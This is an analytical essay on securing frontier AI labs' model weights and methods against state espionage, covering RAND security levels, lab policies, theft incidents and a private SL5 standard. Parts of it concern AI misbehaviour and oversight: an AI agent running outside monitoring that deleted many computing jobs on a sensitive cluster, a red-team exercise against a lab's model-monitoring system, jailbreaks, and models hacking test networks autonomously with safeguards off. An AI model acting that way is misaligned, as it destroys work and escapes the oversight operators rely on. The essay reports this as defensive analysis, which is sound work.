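# Can private AI labs be secured against state espionage without a government project?

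## What would stop a state from stealing an AI model, and why does Aschenbrenner say only a government project could?

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, hold technology that foreign governments want. A state that copied a leading model could run it without paying for the research, data and computing power behind it. Preventing such theft has become its own subject within AI governance, and people who work on it disagree about how much of the job private companies can do and how much the state has to do.

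Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work of human experts across most fields. He argued that a private company probably could not keep AGI from a foreign intelligence service that had made stealing it its first priority. He expected the United States to end up with a government project, in which the state runs or directs AGI development under national-security secrecy, even if private companies employ the staff. But evidence that labs need the government's help does not by itself show that the government must run or direct their work.

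DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reported that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

### Weights and methods

A spy inside a frontier lab would want the model weights and the lab's algorithmic secrets. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. The algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building a better model, and they are in code, documents and people's heads.

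The standard reference on guarding weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND (2024) published shortly before Aschenbrenner's essays. RAND chose weights partly because a thief who takes them gets the product of expensive training and can run the model cheaply. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief can use the model without the lab's monitoring and train away its refusals. RAND also thought weights were more practical to protect, because they are big and few people need to read them directly, whereas a model's architecture is small and many engineers have to know it.

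Limiting outgoing bandwidth can make model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. If the weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, copying them out takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 185 days, which gives defenders half a year to notice. Such a cap hinders a thief far more than a customer, because the model's ordinary output is text, which takes up very little space. It wouldn't protect a key training method, which one person can pass to another in a single conversation.

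The 185-day estimate is somewhat optimistic. RAND warned that a thief could copy the weights at reduced precision, or take only part of them, and still get a useful model. It advised labs to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the real one. On that assumption, the theft would take less than three weeks over the slow connection, so a serious cap has to be much lower than a megabit per second.

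### From criminals to states

According to its methodology chapter, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier labs and six government national-security personnel. From the interviews and the literature, it identified 38 attack vectors (ways of getting at the weights) in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software to bribery, sabotaged supplies and armed break-ins. The experts then estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each attack, in one operation against an average technology company with basic protection.

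For some attacks, the estimated chance of success rises steeply with the attacker's capability. For a spy applying for a job at the lab, the experts gave amateurs, professional hackers and crime syndicates at most a 20 percent chance, a standard state operation 40 to 60 percent, and a top-priority state operation more than 80 percent. These are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals.

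For each class of attacker, RAND defined a security level that should stop it and listed the measures that level requires. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
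| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Few copies, restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that a top state puts first | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation, eight independent layers |

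RAND's SL3 is the first level that addresses the insider threat, meaning theft or sabotage by someone with authorised access, whether that person acts alone or under bribery or coercion. Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, explained the difficulty in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. If a lab lets 50 people read the weights and is 98 percent sure that each is honest, the chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. To push the risk below 10 percent, the lab would have to be 99.8 percent sure of each person. The 98 percent is Nevo's hypothetical, and the calculation treats the 50 as independent, but no plausible vetting gets a company to 99.8 percent. SL3 therefore relies on restricting people's ability to copy the weights. Researchers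 work through interfaces that let them use the weights without copying them, and only about 20 people can make a full copy.

RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run SL4-level operations more than 100 times a year. An attacker at this level has legal cover at home, access to communications networks and a stock of "zero-days", software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Nevo pointed to Chinese regulations that require researchers and companies with any presence in China to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. Once a state has a flaw, using it for another break-in takes little extra effort.

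A lab facing that opponent has to assume that any piece of software will fail, so SL4 moves the critical protections into hardware. The weights sit on physically separate machines, whose outgoing connections have a low capacity that no hacker can raise by changing a setting. RAND suggested capping a year's total output at around 5 percent of the size of the weights. For the 2-terabyte file, that is 100 gigabytes a year. Stealing the whole file would then take twenty years, or two years if a tenth of it were enough for the thief. RAND also asked for confidential computing where available, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted in use so that even the host machine cannot read it. In mid-2024, the versions for AI chips did not yet protect against physical attack.

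RAND also wanted organisational changes, including a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state hackers, with a veto over product decisions. The lab would keep phones and laptops away from the machines, vet its investors, and put staff with direct access through a reliability programme modelled on the one for US nuclear weapons personnel, with support from counterintelligence agencies "if possible". So RAND treats government help as desirable at this security level, which is one below the top.

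SL5 corresponds roughly to what Aschenbrenner calls state-proof security, protection that would probably defeat a top-priority theft by the most capable states. Outside production use, the weights are kept behind an air gap, on a network physically separated from all others. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave that network, and several people have to approve each transfer. To serve customers, the lab would put the weights inside tamper-proof devices that can run the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI. Nobody works on the system alone. Armed guards watch the site, and executives get personal protection to make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to threaten them. The lab builds its own software and hardware or buys from suppliers that the national security community trusts. If the service breaks down, it stays offline until someone can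 repair it without relaxing the security rules.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would likely require "assistance from the national security community". It defined SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attackers, whereas systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" theirs. Much of the obstacle was technical, because several of the measures did not exist yet, and a government that had seized a lab that summer would have lacked them too. RAND asked for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, but said the government need not accredit it.

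The experts disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, and others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state. Either view weakens the case for a government project. If SL3 is enough, a well-run company can protect its weights alone, and if nothing is enough, nationalising the lab will not protect them. The case for a project depends on a top state being able to defeat the best private security but not the best government security. RAND's levels are compatible with that, but its interviews do not establish it.

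### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner argues that a model will be especially worth stealing once it can do the work of an AI researcher, because a thief could set thousands of copies to work on the next model. China could then go from far behind to level within a month, and the US would lose the lead he wants it to use for safety work. He considers the labs' methods almost as valuable. He estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold each year, so keeping several years of that progress secret would give the labs an advantage equivalent to a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

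In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Beijing had not yet grasped what AGI would mean and was holding back its most extreme methods. Once it understood, he expected it to commit billions of dollars, thousands of people and possibly special forces to stealing AI models. He therefore argued that labs should judge their security against that future effort, and start work at once because secure data centres take years to design and build.

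Aschenbrenner argues that only a government can subject employees to intense vetting, threaten them with prison for leaking, give data centres military-grade protection and draw on what the National Security Agency (NSA) knows about state hackers. Companies also face a commons problem. A lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for security may lose to a rival that does not, even though the country would be better off if every lab accepted it, because slightly slower progress with the secrets intact is better than full speed with everything stolen.

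Aschenbrenner concedes that private firms could probably resist ordinary economic espionage if they adopted the practices of secretive trading firms, which protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He took the arrest of an engineer accused of taking AI code from Google as a sign that the labs were far from meeting even that standard. He also admits that the government's own security record is imperfect.

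In *The Project*, a later essay in the series, Aschenbrenner concludes that good enough security against the full force of Chinese espionage is "probably impossible for a private company", and that security alone is almost reason enough for a government project. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the state, in which researchers would not have to become soldiers or civil servants. He calls this arrangement "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. He also says his main claim is a prediction that the project will happen, whether or not anyone should want it.

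### Where the argument jumps

Most of these steps support government help, but the claim that a government project is needed rests on one estimate. Aschenbrenner reports that a security expert thought China could probably still steal AGI weights after an all-out private effort, if the theft were its top priority, and that getting the probability down to single digits would take "more or less, a government project". He does not say who the expert is, how the expert reached the figure, or what the expert meant by a project. He also does not give the risk for a private lab with full support from the intelligence agencies, which is the number that matters most here.

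His wording shifts between the two claims. In the same paragraph as the estimate, he writes that state-proof security is possible only "with government help". *The Project* calls for "extensive cooperation" from the intelligence community. RAND likewise wrote of assistance and never of ownership or direction. The government also seems able to use the powers on Aschenbrenner's list without running the labs. An agency can vet a company's staff or test its networks without choosing what the company trains. The commons problem requires a rule that binds every lab equally, and regulation could in principle supply one.

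One could fairly reply that a lab at SL5 would have the state involved in its hiring, buildings, suppliers and researchers' travel. Such a lab may be private mainly in name, and Aschenbrenner's definition of a project is loose enough to include it. I think this makes the difference between a secured private lab and a government project smaller, but doesn't eliminate it. Keeping spies out requires control over who enters and what leaves, but it doesn't obviously require control over what the lab builds, when it releases a model or whom it sells to. Under a project, the state would make those decisions.

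The prediction about Chinese effort has held up in part. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The agencies write that this began by late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". But awareness is much less than a top-priority intelligence operation. Distillation also uses the same interfaces as paying customers, so an air gap around the weights would not stop it unless the lab also stopped selling access.

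### Secrets that cannot be locked in a data centre

Algorithmic secrets are harder for everyone to protect than model weights. Aschenbrenner thought protecting them was more urgent, because labs were already working out the methods for AGI. He also thought it was possible, because perhaps only a few dozen people at a lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and a lab can vet and monitor that many.

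RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors. The report supports Aschenbrenner's view of how valuable these insights are. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. A stolen method remains useful in every later model, but unlike stolen weights, which work at once, it requires chips and skilled engineers to use.

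They are less hopeful about restricting knowledge to a small circle of people. Many methods are useful only once engineers across the company know them, and the most valuable ones are often the simplest to explain. The experts worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, seduction and researchers saying too much at conferences. Even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees.

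The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means splitting the work so that no one person knows all of it. At the fourth of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' levels, against standard state operations, encryption separates the compartments, and staff report their relationships and accept strict limits on foreign travel. At the fifth, researchers hold security clearances or something equivalent, do no remote work and may live on site, and nobody in a top compartment works in another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this last rule suits AI research badly because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and they think completely isolating such knowledge may be infeasible.

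They say some measures at the top two levels "might not be achievable without governmental assistance or involvement", which is as measured as RAND was in 2024 on the role of government. Their experts mostly agreed that strong protection against states was necessary and would be costly, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the disruption. A government project would face the same choice, since its researchers would also have to talk to one another to do their work.

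## How close are the leading labs to that standard?

In August 2026 Anthropic said that it could not yet protect its models from state hackers who use zero-days, and that no other frontier lab could either. Both claims come from its risk report, which the security blog ai.rud.is summarised in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's admission about its own security is credible because a company gains little by making it, but its claim about other labs is weaker evidence because it can't inspect their networks.

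### Anthropic

Anthropic guards its most capable models under its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard, which it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic described the security half of the standard as protecting the weights against non-state threats, and by August 2026 it was naming cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies as threats the standard covered. RAND's SL3, a separate standard with a similar name, should also stop an employee with access to the weights from stealing them, but ASL-3 does not aim to stop the employees best placed to do so.

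Anthropic made that exclusion eight days before it launched Opus 4. Until then, ASL-3 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, defines sophisticated insiders by access rather than training, as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

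ASL-3 was meant to reduce the danger that many people might get help with chemical or biological weapons from an unguarded model, and the changelog justifies the revision on that basis. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets around the model's refusals, could spread to far more people than a stolen file, and few employees could steal the file. This reasoning is reasonable for that danger, but a state that wants the model for its own AI programme needs only one employee who could steal it.

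The February report lists ten controls. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive networks, requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and lets only approved software run on staff devices. Users of privileged accounts have to log in again every hour, and a stolen login doesn't work from an unapproved network. These are real obstacles, but Anthropic doesn't publish the bandwidth cap, which determines whether copying the weights would take days or years. Anthropic says that stopping sophisticated insiders and state attackers would need "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

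Anthropic's policy also recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI can either replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons or automate the work of large research teams. Since a rewrite in February 2026, these have been recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful lab paused to build defences, the least careful labs would set the pace.

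Anthropic's own policy now describes the commons problem that Aschenbrenner raised. Anthropic promises that if it clearly leads on a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such a case, it promises to match them or delay until it can. For the wider problem, it favours having outside bodies judge every frontier lab's safety case, which is regulation rather than a government project.

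Even if the whole industry followed the recommendation, a gap would remain. The policy's goal is assurance that stolen weights would not help even teams backed by top-tier states cause a catastrophe, and SL4 is expected to be roughly enough. But SL4 is not meant to stop a state's top-priority operations, and Aschenbrenner expects model theft to become a top priority once AI can automate AI research.

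Anthropic (2026) sets out its plans for stronger security in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, including a project to explore how the company could work under extreme security. The first phase was due in May 2026, but that month Anthropic postponed it to September so that the same people could work on ordinary hardening. It also said early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

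By October Anthropic had built a prototype of its key workflows and infrastructure under such conditions, and had run real workloads in it to find out how much productivity it would lose. It had not focused on matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun to put the necessary controls into its production systems. This is more than the May update suggested. But the roadmap gives no figure for the lost productivity, which would help show whether a company under competitive pressure could work this way.

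Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, months before its July 2027 target for completing "a strong majority" of a list of hardening improvements. By January 2027, it also wants to have central records of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. That would start to address the insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out, although monitoring may only reveal a theft after it has happened.

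### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI described much of the necessary technology a month before Aschenbrenner published his essays. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024), it called for AI chips that can prove their identity cryptographically, so that weights stay encrypted until they reach an approved chip. It also called for networks that can run without an internet connection, tighter physical security at data centres, and audits designed for AI. These measures overlap heavily with those in RAND's top two levels. OpenAI presented them as work for the whole industry and did not say that it already had them.

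The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets security requirements for models that reach either of two thresholds of dangerous capability, High and Critical. For High models, it lists kinds of control, such as layered defences, restricted access and independent audits, but doesn't tie them to a RAND level. For Critical models, it commits OpenAI to halting further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework leaves that standard to be defined later.

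That promise became relevant with OpenAI's Astra model. Before releasing it, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and that it had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls accordingly. By OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI has since rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. In RAND's scheme, zero-days are a large part of what separates state hackers from criminals, so a thief who stole one of these models could use it to find zero-days that help steal OpenAI's next model.

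The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened security after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a rival model that January. Staff could discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues the company had admitted to it. OpenAI also kept some technology on offline computers, controlled entry to certain rooms with fingerprint scans, and blocked unapproved internet connections. Limiting who can discuss a project and keeping technology offline are the right kind of measures against a state, but a news report can't show how consistently OpenAI applies them.

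Google DeepMind refers to RAND's scale most directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of a Google AI research team. Anthropic chose the same level for automated research. Google DeepMind also attached a condition similar to Anthropic's. It described such measures as recommendations for the industry collectively, and said its own adoption might depend on whether other developers did the same.

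### What an outsider can check

The best-known public ratings provide little information about how well labs guard against theft. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has independent experts grade companies on public evidence and survey answers. Its December 2025 *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The grades cover six areas, including current harms, governance and safety frameworks, but protection of model weights is not one of them. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies' risk management mainly from their published policies. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. A lab could improve either result by writing a better policy without changing its network.

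*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put its fictional leading lab at about SL2 in early 2026, with SL3 in progress and protection against states "barely on the horizon". This was an informed guess about the industry rather than the result of an audit, but it agrees with what Anthropic has said about its own security.

Labs have good reason to keep details of their defences private, since a full account would help an attacker. Anthropic withholds parts of its roadmap, and the August risk report blacks out caveats on six of the ten security controls without identifying which six. The public therefore knows, for example, that a two-person approval rule exists, but not whether it has exceptions.

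Outsiders with access to a lab's systems can find problems that no reader of its public policies could. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own models' behaviour. According to ai.rud.is, the exercise turned up several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed only some of them. The exercise tested how well Anthropic monitors its AI agents, not whether a spy could steal the weights.

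### The known incidents

Linwei Ding's case is the best documented, because it went to trial. Ding, a Google software engineer, began stealing material in May 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Over about a year he took more than two thousand pages on the hardware and software Google's data centres use to train large AI models. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted material into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account.

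Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while in China. According to the indictment, a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office so that he would seem to be at work. Google then learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI company. It searched its logs and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was by then about 19 months old.

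Whether a state was involved is still in dispute. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). By October Ding was appealing the remaining convictions (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

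China could have benefited from Ding's theft without directing it. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) recounts trial evidence that Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, and wrote that he would help China reach internationally competitive computing power. A government that rewards people for bringing such knowledge home will get some of it from volunteers. It is more worrying for the labs that an unsophisticated thief went unnoticed for so long at Google. The company has faced state hackers since at least 2010, when it disclosed that an attack from China had taken some of its intellectual property.

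In July 2024, *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The newspaper did not explain how OpenAI detected the intrusion or how executives reached that conclusion about the hacker. Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep China from stealing its secrets.

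In the third incident, outsiders gained the use of a model but not its weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label training data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was keeping from general release because of its hacking ability. Mythos Preview remained accessible to them for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody accessed the weights. It does not mention any state involvement or explain how Anthropic found out.

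None of these incidents shows a state stealing a frontier model. In all three, people got around the defences by fairly ordinary means, and two of them exposed methods rather than weights. But the sample is badly skewed because it includes only incidents that became public. Ding drew attention to himself, and the public learned of the OpenAI intrusion only because people talked to a reporter more than a year later. A competent intelligence service would leave no such trail, so the public record would probably look clean whether or not one had stolen a model.

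Labs may not know how close they are to that standard. Anthropic's August report describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent was running outside the company's monitoring, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. If it had copied files instead, the originals would have stayed in place, and no missing file would have alerted staff.

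### The falling price of an attack

ASL-3 defines the attackers it is meant to stop partly by their skill, and AI is making that skill easier to acquire. In a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. If criminals can build new zero-day attacks, they fall outside the group ASL-3 is meant to stop, even though Anthropic has not changed the standard's wording.

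The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how fast this is happening by testing models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the models try to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a corporate network whose design had gone through a security review, and the institute did not deliberately include a way in.

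The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into this network without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The median cost was $168, less than the budget of up to $1,000 per operation that RAND allowed its weakest class of attacker, the amateur.

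The test conditions favoured the models because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally keep the public from using these models for hacking, so the $168 leaves out the cost of getting an unrestricted model. A state can train or steal one, and according to the ai.rud.is post, freely available models such as GLM 5.3 are already about as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. A real lab would also have people watching for intruders, and it can use the newest models to find its own weaknesses before anyone else has access to those models.

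*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre took the result as a reason for organisations to reassess their resilience now. For the labs, the result strengthens RAND's case for moving the critical protections into hardware, because a model that finds new flaws in a few hours still can't send data through a low-capacity cable any faster than a human hacker could. The limits on outgoing data that Anthropic described in February operate at the network level, and its isolated environments were still mostly prototypes in October.

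## Could labs borrow the state's powers without being taken over?

A frontier lab can cap its outgoing data on its own, but it can't check job applicants against an intelligence agency's files, charge an engineer who leaks under the secrecy laws, or learn from classified reports which of its suppliers Chinese hackers have already broken into. Aschenbrenner's case for a government project rests on powers like these, so it matters whether a government can lend them to a company it doesn't run.

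| Power | What a lab can do alone | How the state could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Deep background checks | Check criminal records, past employers and public sources | Clearances under a classified contract, or an agency's advice on particular staff; new law to go further |
| Prison for leaks | Report stolen trade secrets to prosecutors | A contract that makes the work classified, or new law |
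| Armed protection | Hire armed guards | Contract or regulation |
| Classified warnings | Buy commercial threat reports | Agreement with an agency, and clearances for the staff who read them |
| Testing by intelligence agencies | Hire private testers | Voluntary agreement |
| Retaliation against the thief | Sue | Government policy only |

Armed protection is among the easiest state powers to borrow. Private guards already defend American nuclear power stations to a federal regulator's standards, and they could defend data centres in the same way.

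The threat of prison for leaks is the hardest state power for labs to borrow. Under the Economic Espionage Act, a person who steals a trade secret faces up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. But prosecutors have to prove intent, and the espionage charges against Linwei Ding failed on that point. An engineer who carelessly describes a training method at a conference has probably broken only a confidentiality agreement. The laws on classified information are stricter, but the government can normally classify only information that it owns, controls or has paid someone to produce. A lab that wanted this protection for all its methods would have to bring them under government control, which would make it close to a government project.

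Congress could pass a law making AI methods secret while leaving the labs private. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapon designs are secret from the moment they exist, even if a private citizen works them out alone. A similar law for AI would also restrict what researchers can publish, and courts have never settled how far such a law can go. The government sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979 over an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

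### How defence contractors do it

Private companies build some of America's most secret weapons. Northrop Grumman makes the B-21 stealth bomber and General Dynamics builds nuclear submarines. Both work under the National Industrial Security Program, which sets federal rules for companies that handle classified information.

A company can join only if an agency, or a contractor already in the programme, sponsors it because a contract requires access to secrets. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines who owns the company and whether foreigners could influence it, clears its senior managers and inspects its security. Employees who need access fill in a long form about their finances, foreign contacts, drug use and personal history, and lying on it is a crime. Government investigators check the answers, and the government decides who gets a clearance.

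The state can lend a firm its vetting and secrecy laws without running it, and the firm keeps its shareholders, managers and other customers. Boeing, for example, sells airliners around the world while it builds military aircraft in closed areas. It is less clear whether these protections are enough to stop a determined state. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on Boeing's C-17 transport plane and other military aircraft.

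Much of this arrangement depends on having the government as the customer. The Pentagon pays for a submarine's security as part of the price, whereas a lab would have to pay for its own. A submarine has no public users, but a lab that sells access to a model has to let millions of strangers query it, and some could use its outputs to train a copy, which is called distillation. A shipbuilder's contract specifies which information is secret, while a lab's researchers constantly develop new methods that nobody has classified. The government also grants clearances only to US citizens, with a limited substitute for a few others, which would be a serious problem for labs that recruit worldwide.

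### A private standard for stopping a state

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published the first draft of a standard describing how a lab could reach RAND's top security level mostly by its own efforts. The task force is a non-profit whose technical group includes about 100 specialists from frontier labs, government and data-centre companies. In the draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) thank the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former NSA cybersecurity director, but note that these people do not necessarily endorse it.

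The draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker of RAND's top level, with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Labs aren't expected to adopt the whole standard at once. The aim is for a lab to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

The lab's most sensitive work would run on an air-gapped network. This network could connect several sites, including offices in San Francisco, over lines that pass through two encryption devices from different makers, in case one has a flaw. It would contain "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks for the weights and the machines that use them. Each enclave would stay in one building and run only code the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave, as RAND also recommended.

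The cap on data leaving the enclave works only if the weights are much larger than the results researchers need. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, but they leave each lab to set the limit. Anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. That could rule out training one model across several sites, and they ask for ideas on how to avoid this problem.

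No public products run on this network. The draft is mainly for a lab close to automating AI research, when its best model may be worth more used internally than sold. This solves the mass-market problem as long as the lab is willing to keep the model to itself. A lab that needed the revenue would have to run the model somewhere less secure, or keep it internal and sell a weaker one.

Some of the best equipment is also reserved for government work. Only agencies and their contractors can get the encryption devices that the NSA certifies for classified traffic or use the Pentagon's programme of trusted chip factories. Commercial AI chips also lag in security. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host machine's processor to keep memory isolated, and the commercial versions still come with no guarantee against physical attack. A government project using those chips would have the same weakness.

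The secure rooms follow the construction rules for US intelligence facilities, with no windows or wireless devices, but the company's own security chief certifies them. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question. Government inspectors could solve the problem by checking the rooms, without running the lab.

The target date may be too early or too late. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues estimate in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that labs could reach SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active support from the national security agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that labs on their present path will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. Anthropic thinks such automation could be possible as early as 2027, and has been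 prototyping its own isolated networks. Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, according to the research training programme MATS, so there may soon be evidence about how much of the design works.

### Who may work there

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), based on the access it gives to the weights and the systems that protect them. All staff complete a private version of the government's clearance form, and the lab checks their answers against sources a company may lawfully use.

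| Tier | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access | Periodic criminal checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | As SenL-1, with more frequent screening | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Two-person approval, notice of travel |
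| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | Intensive monitoring; new screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

They call this the strongest feasible private version of government clearances but still consider it "inherently limited". Their first open question is whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5, or whether labs need classified contracts, information from agencies or new legal powers. A company can interview an applicant's referees, but it can't check whether any of them appears in an intelligence file.

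To compensate, the draft requires two people for sensitive operations. In Nevo's hypothetical lab, where each of 50 people has a 2 percent chance of being dishonest, both members of a random pair would be dishonest about once in 2,500 times. The requirement helps a lot against a lone thief but less against an intelligence service, which can recruit one insider and then try to recruit the colleague who shares the shift.

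State law restricts vetting too. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer who commissions an outside investigation of an applicant must disclose its scope and let the applicant request a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, since they can't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress override the state procedures for a few defined jobs. Either change would give labs much of the vetting ability they lack, without requiring a government project.

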